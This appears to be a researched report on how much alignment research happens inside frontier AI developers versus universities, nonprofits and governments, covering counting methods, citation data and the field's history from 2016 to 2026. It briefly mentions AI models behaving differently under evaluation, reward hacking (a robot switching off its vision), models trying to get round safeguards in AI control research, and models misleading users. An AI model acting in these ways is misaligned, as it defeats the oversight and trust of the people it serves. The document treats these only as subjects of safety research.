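# How much alignment research is done inside frontier AI developers, and how much outside

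## What is counted, who counts as inside, and how a paper is divided

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and on finding out whether they do. It includes training methods, such as teaching a model from human ratings of its answers, and tests, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. Some of this work is done inside frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The rest is done in universities, nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes, or by independent researchers.

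The share of alignment research done inside frontier AI developers depends heavily on how it is counted. The three developers led fewer than a tenth of the AI safety papers that the three largest machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to the summer of 2026. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six leading American universities and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Both findings can be true, because the developers can employ a minority of a field's authors and still produce its most-cited papers. Part of the gap, though, comes from decisions about which papers belong to the field, which employers are "inside", and how to count a paper with authors on both sides.

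### Alignment and the wider field of AI safety

Researchers don't agree on what alignment means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, starts from the common definition that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intend. Scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice most use a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." That requires both training and checking, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls forward and backward alignment.

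AI safety research includes alignment but also covers robustness (good behaviour on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), safeguards against misuse, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Most datasets count this wider field, not alignment alone. However, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, because a system can do what its maker intended and still be unsafe.

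The share of alignment research done inside frontier developers depends on what counts as alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three meanings of the word. On the "task reliability" meaning, an AI is aligned when it does what people want of it, so a paper that makes a vision model's captions more accurate is alignment research. "Social judiciousness" is about whether AI systems worsen undesirable trends in society, such as bias or misinformation. "Takeover avoidance" is about future systems that pursue harmful ends of their own. Under task reliability, much of a developer's ordinary product work counts as alignment research, published or not, and the inside share grows. Under takeover avoidance, the literature is far smaller, so the work of a few groups inside or outside the developers could change the split.

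Whether to count AI ethics research matters as much. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI counts as AI safety. It also shows that many safety researchers in practice use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 conference papers, of which 2,874 are purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 a mix of the two. Adding the ethics and mixed papers to the safety papers therefore more than doubles the total. According to Strauss and colleagues, ethics and bias research comes mainly from universities, so the broad definition lowers the developers' share.

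Datasets with the same label can also differ in which borderline topics they include. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks research that helps AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes explainability and unwanted bias, but usually not privacy-preserving machine learning or public policy. Strauss and colleagues include privacy and policy.

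### Who is inside

Safety research outside the developers comes from universities such as UC Berkeley and Tsinghua, nonprofits such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, start-ups such as Dynamo AI and RealAI, and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Fellowship programmes such as MATS and Anthropic Fellows pay newcomers to do research for some months under a mentor. The mentor often works elsewhere, sometimes at a developer, so it is unclear whether the fellow's paper should count as inside or outside.

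Companies are harder to classify as inside or outside. Meta and Microsoft both train large models, and Strauss and colleagues count them as developers. In their table of all generative AI papers, not only safety papers, the five companies, including these two, account for about 30% of the eleven institutions' output. Counting Meta and Microsoft as outside lowers that share to about 21%. The table's row for Google DeepMind also covers the rest of Google.

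Chinese companies raise the same difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Under the narrow list of three developers, a safety paper from Alibaba counts as outside research, although Alibaba trains and sells its own large models. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that also trains models, could go under two headings. These decisions affect how a lot of joint work is classified. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba have each published more than 500 papers with university co-authors at leading AI conferences, more than any other company, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

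Some authors have two employers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Strauss and colleagues assign each author to one employer, giving priority to the eleven institutions they track. Both of Kasirzadeh's employers are on that list, and the published rule doesn't clearly settle which one to count. The rule is clear for a professor at a university off the list who spends one day a week at OpenAI. It counts that professor entirely under OpenAI, which favors OpenAI.

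Some papers carry no usable affiliation, and these are not a random sample. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that many AI preprints with unknown affiliations turned out to be joint work between universities and companies. Dropping them makes inside and outside research look more separate than they are.

### Five things to count

Papers are the easiest research output to collect, but they leave out work a developer doesn't publish, and counting them gives a minor paper as much weight as one that changes practice. The count also depends on the source. OpenAlex, an open index of research, had no Anthropic papers when Strauss and colleagues used it, so they took the company's work from its website. Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints, partly because they haven't been peer reviewed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include them because safety researchers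 often release their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

Citations measure attention rather than quality, and they favour older papers. A few famous papers can also make up most of an institution's total. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. They count 17,709 citations for everything OpenAI published.

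A headcount includes people doing unpublished work, which counts of papers and citations miss. But most staff lists don't record what fraction of their time people spend on alignment, so converting a headcount into full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time) means guessing those fractions. A headcount also leaves out resources, so a researcher with an unreleased model and thousands of chips counts the same as a doctoral student with neither.

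Funders often publish their grants to universities and nonprofits, but a developer's spending on alignment is hard to separate from its much larger research budget. Developers also pay researchers more than universities do, so comparing budgets would overstate how many people work inside.

Measuring alignment research by computing power would leave out most theoretical work, which uses very little compared with experiments on large models. Computing power is also hard to attribute, because a training run that teaches a model to follow instructions is both product development and alignment research. I doubt any accounting rule could separate the two cleanly.

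### Dividing a paper between employers

A hypothetical paper has four authors. The first author and two others work at a university, and the remaining author works for a developer.

If a quarter of a paper's authors work at a frontier developer and another institution led the paper, the developer's credit depends on the counting method. Full counting gives every institution on the paper one whole paper, so the developer gets 1. Fractional counting gives each institution its share of the authors, so the developer gets 0.25. Lead attribution gives the whole paper to the institution that led it, often the first author's, so the developer gets 0. Citations are divided the same way, so if the paper has 400, the developer gets 400, 100 or 0.

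Ten such papers give this record:

| Rule | Developer's credit | University's credit | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting, share of papers with a developer author | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Full counting, share of all credit | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Fractional counting | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| Lead attribution | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The choice of counting rule can move the inside share from 0% to 100% without any misreporting. If the developer's employee had been first author on every paper, lead attribution would rise to 100% and the other rows would not change.

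Full counting turns ten papers into twenty credits. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records that critics often object to this, but also gives the reply that full counting measures participation, which is different from what fractional counting measures. That seems right to me. Full counting measures how many safety papers have an author employed by a developer, but not how much of the work developers did. The Leiden Ranking, which compares universities by their publications, makes roughly this distinction, using full counting for collaboration and preferring fractional counting for scientific impact. ETO uses full counting, crediting an organisation with every safety article that has at least one author from that organisation, so adding up its totals for organisations does not give the split between research done inside and outside developers.

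"Fractional" counting can mean several things, so each use of the term needs checking. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish several versions. One divides a paper equally among its authors, which gives the developer in the invented paper 0.25. Another divides it equally among its organisations, which gives the developer 0.5. They prefer the version by authors because, if a paper has nine authors at one organisation and one at another, an even split between the two organisations would probably misstate who did the work. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) shows that many more rules exist.

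Google DeepMind's share of the paper by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh depends on the counting method. Both authors are at Carnegie Mellon, and Kasirzadeh is also at Google DeepMind. Full counting gives Google DeepMind 1. Waltman and van Eck would split Kasirzadeh's half of the paper between her two employers, giving Google DeepMind 0.25. Under the one-employer rule of Strauss and colleagues, it gets 0.5 or nothing, depending on which employer she is assigned. Counting by first author gives it nothing, although the two authors state that they contributed equally.

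None of these rules accounts for what each author did. Fractional counting gives equal credit to a mentor who joined a weekly call and the student who ran every experiment.

### How a paper comes to count as safety research

All of this requires a collection of safety papers to divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they built much of their collection from the output of 35 chosen laboratories and individual researchers. That method works for comparing topics, but using it to measure the split between developers and everyone else would be close to circular, because the list of laboratories largely determines the result.

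The alternative is to sort a large body of papers by machine. Most projects begin with keywords, which are hard to choose. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier study from the Georgetown centre that houses ETO, left out "distributional shift", a standard term in safety research, because people in many other parts of machine learning use it too. Roytburg and Miller include it, along with "testing" and "validation". Strauss and colleagues' list includes "evaluation", "control" and "trust", and roughly half of their generative AI papers matched at least one term on it.

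A second step removes papers that match a word but not the subject. Strauss and colleagues had a language model check each match, and ended with 1,178 papers out of 9,439. They name the model as o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another, which makes the step harder to repeat. ETO trained a classifier instead. Staff labelled articles by hand, and the team then wrote simple labelling rules and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule marked as safety were about safety. The team used these rules to label a large training set for the classifier. Some of those labels were bound to be wrong, and ETO asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

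Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the papers that were not about safety. The second figure can't hold for conference papers in general, since safety and ethics keywords together matched under 12% of the full collection. A better indication of the error is that a language model read the 11,831 papers that had passed and rejected nearly half of them (5,389). The share rejected varied widely, from 11 of 613 papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, to about two thirds of those in the main archive of language-processing papers.

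The effect of wrongly included papers on the developers' measured share depends on who wrote them. Suppose a field has 100 real safety papers and developers wrote 20 of them. A loose filter adds 80 papers on other subjects, about the proportion that Roytburg and Miller had to remove, and developers wrote 4 of those. The measured share is then 24 out of 180, or 13%, instead of 20%. In general, if developers wrote a share *s* of *T* real safety papers and a share *f* of *F* false positives, the measured share is (*sT* + *fF*) / (*T* + *F*), so false positives move the measured share towards *f*. If the 80 extra papers were instead product papers on accuracy and testing, and developers wrote 30 of them, the measured share would be 28%.

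If a count misses a larger fraction of one side's papers than the other's, its estimate of the developers' share will be biased. A classifier that uses titles and abstracts may miss a developer's blog post that has no abstract, or a university paper that never uses the field's vocabulary. An overall accuracy figure won't reveal this bias, so checking for it would take separate error rates for developers' papers and for everyone else's.

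## Industry's growing share of machine learning research as a baseline

Most alignment research uses machine learning methods, and machine learning research has been shifting towards companies for about two decades, so industry's share of it serves as a baseline. If frontier developers' share of alignment research is roughly the same, it needs no explanation specific to alignment. However, "industry" in these datasets usually means any firm, including IBM and Samsung, and not only the three frontier developers.

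### People, papers and models

The standard account is a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Its findings also appear in a short notice from Thompson's institute, MIT IDE, titled *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, and in a longer Brookings policy paper, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. The table lists these findings alongside newer figures from the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly collection of AI statistics.

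| Companies' share of | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities | 21% (2004), almost 70% (2020) | 77% (2022), 65% (2024) |
| Papers | 22% (2000), 38% (2020), at ten leading conferences | 11.5% (2024), all AI publications |
| Models | 11% (2010), 96% (2021), among the largest | 92% (2025), among "notable" models |

Only the row on PhDs is a continuous series. Both sets of figures come from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American computing departments where their graduates went. Companies' share fell recently even though they hired slightly more new AI PhDs, 288 in 2024 compared with 280 in 2022. Over the same period, the number hired by universities rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI treats this as evidence against a "brain drain" from academia.

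The shift toward universities may already be over. The Computing Research Association found that industry's share of new computing PhDs from American universities fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in its *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers degrees from the 2024-25 academic year. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025. These figures cover all of computing, not AI alone, and departments didn't know where more than a quarter of their 2025 graduates went. Still, the 2025 rebound makes it hard to read the 2024 figure as the start of a long return to universities.

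The two figures for papers, 38% and 11.5%, measure different things. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's 38% is the share of conference papers with at least one author who worked for a company. Stanford HAI's 11.5% comes from a set of about 258,000 English-language publications, most of them in journals or online repositories and many far from the frontier of the field. Of those with a known affiliation, universities produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4% and companies 11.5%. Among American publications, companies' share was about a quarter. Alignment researchers publish much of their work at the leading conferences, or as preprints aimed at the same readers, so the conference figure is the closer comparison.

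The model figures also differ in method. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson took the ten largest models of each year and averaged over three years. Stanford HAI uses a list that Epoch AI, a research organisation, curates by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies made 87 on their own, universities made one, and five were joint work. The three frontier developers released 40% of the list (OpenAI 19, Google 12 and Anthropic 7), and Alibaba released 11 models.

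In a fourth series, industry's share depends heavily on whether one counts researchers or papers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and earnings and followed 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%.

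Their definition of industry covers every employer in the data other than universities, colleges and a few kinds of training school, so a researcher who leaves Berkeley for a safety nonprofit counts as having moved to industry. This makes little difference in most of machine learning, since nonprofits produce under 5% of publications by Stanford HAI's count. Nonprofits are far more prominent in alignment, so the 68% shouldn't be used to predict what share of alignment researchers work inside companies.

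### Few papers, many citations

Companies contribute to a minority of AI papers, but other researchers have cited those papers heavily. *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) sorts AI papers published from 2012 to 2021 by their authors' employers. About 72,000 came from universities alone, 3,800 from universities and companies together, and 1,500 from companies alone, so companies took part in roughly 7% of the papers. Company-only papers averaged 83.6 citations and joint papers 70, compared with about 17 for university-only papers.

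One Google paper in the data, on the language model BERT, had more than 15,000 citations, enough to distort an average. Färber and Tampakis therefore repeated the comparison in several ways:

- Without the most-cited outliers in each group, company and joint papers still came out ahead.
- Without Google, the company average fell from 83.6 to 41.3.
- Without the three companies that produced the most AI research, it fell to 24.3. That is still above the universities' 17, but about nine tenths of the gap has gone.
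- At five leading AI conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, yet the median was 5 for both.

The last comparison is the most useful for alignment research. A typical company paper at a leading conference received no more citations than a typical university paper, and the large difference in averages came from the most cited papers. In electrical engineering, which Färber and Tampakis used as a check, company papers averaged slightly fewer citations than university papers, so the pattern isn't a general advantage of corporate science.

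This evidence doesn't establish that companies make research better, because some of their advantage may come from the people they hire. Färber and Tampakis describe earlier work in which AI researchers with a higher average impact were more likely to leave for companies. Those researchers might have written highly cited papers anywhere.

Industry's citation lead may also be shrinking. In Stanford HAI's lists of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, industry produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. These counts exclude joint papers with universities, which have a separate category. Google's name was on seven of the 2024 papers, more than the whole industry total, so at least one must have been joint work. The lists also depend on OpenAlex, which can miss developers' papers, and citations to papers from 2024 are still accumulating. Companies' lead in citations therefore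 seems well established for the 2010s but less certain now.

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compares companies using about 66,000 publications from 2010 to mid-2023. It leaves out universities, so it can't show how much research happens inside companies and how much outside, but it does show how unequal companies are. Google and Microsoft led on total publications and citations. DeepMind, which the study counted separately from Google's other laboratories, had 47 citations per author, and Microsoft had 26.

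They also recorded which known technical innovations were used in each of the ten largest language models with public documentation, and traced each innovation to the organisation that introduced it. Google's innovations, such as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, appeared most often. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often. One of them was instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask and is itself alignment research. Adoption is a better measure of impact in an applied field than citation, but it reflects the choices of the largest models' developers, nearly all of which are companies.

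Publication records are a limited measure because a company could reach the frontier of AI with almost no papers to count. Cottier and colleagues, for example, found Anthropic too new for their publication measures, but estimated that training its Claude 2 model had taken 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which would have made it the third-largest training run at the time.

### How research became concentrated

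The usual explanation for industry's growing share starts with the cost of training. Models improve with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more data and more computing power, and the three have to grow together. By 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, according to Brookings. Demand for graphics chips on Canada's national computing platform for academics rose 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it. Budgets explain much of the gap between companies and academics. American federal agencies outside defence spent about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

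Training a large model takes specialised engineers as well as money for chips, because the work has to be divided across many processors and restarted when some of them fail. Few university groups employ such engineers. Companies with popular products also collect data that nobody else has. For example, WhatsApp users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Researchers who want to work on the largest systems therefore have a reason to join a company even if it pays no more than a university.

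The pay gap between industry and universities has widened for top AI researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found that earnings at the top 1% threshold in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities, the threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Moves from universities to companies sped up from about 2017, mostly among younger researchers going to large, long-established firms. Those who moved permanently earned 63% more than comparable researchers who changed jobs within academia.

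After moving to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained many more patents. This is why industry's share of researchers can rise by 20 percentage points while its share of papers rises by five. Much of the knowledge needed to train large models is unwritten, so researchers take it with them when they leave. Universities then have fewer people who can teach it, which gives the next group of students another reason to leave.

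Computing costs alone don't quite explain the timing of industry's growing share. According to survey figures that Stanford HAI reproduces, the share of new AI PhDs going to companies rose from 21% in 2004 to 49% in 2010. Deep learning, which made training so expensive, took off after a success in image recognition in 2012. More than half of the increase up to 2020 therefore happened before large training runs became common. Ordinary commercial demand for people who could work with data must have caused a good part of the increase, and computing costs then added to it.

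### Which of these causes reach alignment research

Training costs matter less for alignment research than for building models, because much of the research requires no training run. Theory is the clearest case. A mathematician working on what it would mean for a system to accept correction is at no disadvantage without a data centre. Companies publish little theory. When Färber and Tampakis matched keywords to subfields of AI, they found that terms from its philosophical and theoretical foundations hardly appeared in papers with a company author, while computer vision terms appeared there at more than twice the average rate.

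Other outside researchers study models that companies have already trained. They can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and examine or alter its internal workings. They can also send questions to a closed model through a paid interface and study the answers. Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as available through such an interface, and unrestricted open weights were the next most common form of release. In both cases the developer has paid for the training, so the researcher pays only to run the model, although this can be expensive for large experiments.

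Access to a finished model doesn't include access to its training process. The developers of 80 of those 95 models did not release the training code. An outside group can show that a closed model misleads users in some situation, but usually can't rerun its training with one stage changed to find out why. Outside researchers can also write their own test questions, but they need the developer's records to study how a model treats millions of real users. For studies like these, the general explanation applies to alignment research almost unchanged.

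In most of machine learning, researchers outside industry depend mainly on universities and public grants. Alignment researchers can also get money from philanthropic foundations, which fund fellowships and research at nonprofits and universities. This lets people work on alignment full time without joining a company or a faculty, an option that barely exists in areas such as image classification.

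Foundations can keep outside groups running, but they are unlikely to match top industry pay. Running alignment experiments on large models takes largely the same skills as building those models, so developers recruit from the same people and bid against the same competitors. Higher pay should therefore draw alignment researchers into industry too, and their publishing should fall after the move. However, most of the movers in the Census data went to firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so results from large, older firms may not describe them well.

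### What the baseline predicts

If alignment research followed the rest of machine learning, companies would write few of its papers. In Färber and Tampakis's sample of papers from five leading conferences, companies alone wrote about 5%, and a company took part in about 19%. If each paper were credited to whoever led it, companies' share would lie between 5% and 19%, depending on how many of the joint papers they led. The years and conferences differ, but frontier developers' share of safety papers, under a tenth, is about what this baseline predicts, so it isn't evidence that developers neglect safety.

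On this baseline, companies' papers would also average many more citations than other papers, mostly because of a few very famous ones, while their typical paper would be cited about as often as anyone else's. The citation lead that Strauss and colleagues found for developers' safety papers is therefore the ordinary pattern across AI. Companies would also employ a larger share of researchers than their share of papers suggests, and would control nearly all of the frontier models that the field studies.

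Outside researchers probably do a larger share of alignment theory and of tests on released models than they do of machine learning research overall, because neither needs a training run and foundations will pay for both. They probably do very little of the work that involves changing how the newest models are trained.

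## How alignment research spread across companies, universities, nonprofits and governments, 2016 to 2026

Machine learning research moved from universities into companies, but much of the early alignment research came from a small nonprofit and a philosophy institute. Companies and computer science departments did little of it. Over the next decade, alignment research grew both inside and outside companies, and well-known researchers moved in both directions.

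### The field around 2016

The two oldest groups were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. Both asked mostly theoretical questions about what very capable future systems would do. The field was tiny. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online list of research groups and their estimated sizes, a reader who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people did research on existential risk from AI at that time.

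In 2016, DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which started in December 2015, were beginning to hire people to work on safety. OpenAI was still a nonprofit then, so classifying institutions by legal form would have grouped it with MIRI.

Researchers inside and outside companies often worked together from the start. In June 2016, DeepMind announced joint research with Oxford on a "kill switch" for AI systems, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), appeared two weeks later and became the best-known paper of the period. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley. If each author counts for one sixth of the paper, companies produced four sixths of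 it, or three sixths if OpenAI counts as a nonprofit.

The paper set out five problems, using an imaginary cleaning robot as the running example:

- Avoiding side effects: the robot shouldn't knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to behave well even though people can check its work only now and then.
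- Safe exploration: it can experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and aimed to ground it in machine learning research. That moved the subject towards skills that companies were already hiring for. Universities could still contribute at that point, since a doctoral student could study most of these problems with small simulated agents.

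Universities also got their first large centre. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre (CHAI) under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The grantmaker expected an academic centre to help establish the field and make it easier for researchers to enter. In January 2021 it renewed the funding with $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

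The funder, Open Philanthropy, was also close to researchers inside companies. Karnofsky (2016), in a post with the same title as the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, now works at Anthropic.

In its first years, the field gained people both inside and outside AI developers, while its subject moved from philosophy to machine learning. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant rise in publications from 2015. It also noted that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work, for security reasons, so paper counts were already missing some outside research.

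### Language models and a third developer, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, gave alignment researchers something new to study, a general system that anyone with access could question in plain English and that often failed to do what its users wanted. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already developed a way to train models from human ratings of their behaviour, and it also worked on language models. Over the next few years, much of the field moved from studying simulated robots to studying language models.

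The shift to large language models changed the split between company and outside research even where no researchers changed jobs. A university group could build its own simulated agent but couldn't train a model like GPT-3, so outside researchers came to depend on companies' models or on the smaller open ones that volunteer groups such as EleutherAI started to train.

In 2021 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were among a group of former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic. Because they moved from one frontier developer to another, the share of alignment research done inside such companies did not change. The larger effect came later, as Anthropic trained its own large models and kept hiring alignment researchers, becoming the third big employer of them among frontier developers. If the founders had instead set up a nonprofit that trained no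 models, the inside share would have dropped immediately, and the Anthropic teams that later recruited from universities would not have existed.

Paul Christiano, another of the paper's authors, instead left OpenAI and in 2021 started the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory. Redwood Research, which began the same year, became known for research on AI control, or how to get useful work from a model even if it is trying to get round its safeguards. The MATS fellowship programme, also started in 2021, let newcomers enter the field without a doctorate or a job at a developer.

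Many more groups followed. The table sorts the 69 entries in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* by the founding year listed there.

| Founded | Frontier developers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 1 (Google DeepMind) | 4 |
| 2016 to 2019 | 1 (OpenAI) | 7 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 1 (Anthropic) | 25 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 0 | 30 |

Almost all the growth in the number of organisations was outside the frontier developers. This doesn't show where most researchers work, because Anthropic and a researcher working alone each count as one entry, and a developer can double its safety staff without adding an entry. Some of the dates are rough (the list has OpenAI starting in 2016), and groups that closed early may be missing. Even so, 55 new outside groups in six years is a lot for a small field, and foundations funded many of them.

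### Governments and evaluators, 2023 and 2024

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is part of a government department, and much of its work is testing developers' models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies.

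UK AISI has hired experienced people from companies, though it pays less. Its technical staff, now more than 100, include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its *The Alignment Project*. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led safety teams at both. In *Why I joined AISI*, he called direct technical work critically important, but argued that coordination was important too and short of resources. A government institute can talk to all the developers at once, which an employee of one of them can't easily do.

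Two nonprofits that test models also date from 2023. METR grew out of ARC, and Apollo Research started in London.

Testing of this kind depends on the developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. A developer that withdrew access would reduce the amount of outside research without hiring or dismissing anyone.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

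The largest public promise of alignment research inside a developer came on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the effort over the four years.

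OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered $10 million to outside researchers through *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for $150,000 each, half of it for computing and research costs.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members, of whom there were about 25, that it would reassign them within the company. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't comment. But Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports their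 main claim.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Their account suggests that the cause was mostly internal politics, because the team had lost its only member with enough standing to argue for chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean that OpenAI never gave the promise much priority.

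The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so an even split would give the team 5% of that amount each year. If total capacity had doubled by the following summer, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 2.5% of the new total that year.

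When OpenAI closed the team, few of its members left frontier developers, at least at first. Most stayed at OpenAI, and Leike went to Anthropic, another frontier developer. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which counts as outside only because the list of frontier developers is short. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the months before, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very capable AI responsibly.

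The effect on what OpenAI studied was probably greater. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike with a plan that emphasized testing models under development much more than theory about future ones. At the end of 2025, Arb Research's yearly survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), listed several safety teams at OpenAI, including one called Alignment, but "no named successor to Superalignment."

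### Outside groups that closed in 2024

Only three of the 69 entries in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* have a closing year, and all three are groups outside the frontier developers that closed in 2024. The field's two oldest groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, stopped doing research within a year of each other. Oxford shut the institute, and MIRI turned to public advocacy after concluding that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

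The third was New York University's Alignment Research Group, which Sam Bowman had led since 2022. Arb Research lists Bowman as head of Anthropic's alignment evaluations team. Anca Dragan took a similar path. *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center* (TerraSwarm, 2016), a notice from another Berkeley research project, lists her as one of CHAI's founding investigators. She now appears among the leading names in safety at Google DeepMind.

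Bowman and Dragan moved from universities to companies, the usual path in machine learning. Irving left a company for a government institute, and Christiano left one for a nonprofit.

### Company and government money for outside research, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the outside groups were attracting much more money. That year Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, set up LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is building a system called Scientist AI. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, so that it has no aims of its own to hide. This kind of research suits a nonprofit because developers are competing to sell agents.

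In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put at over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and made its first 60 grants, an average of roughly £450,000 each, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one in thirteen of the more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, succeeded. A lack of money was therefore still holding back a good deal of proposed work, though many of the rejected projects may have been weak.

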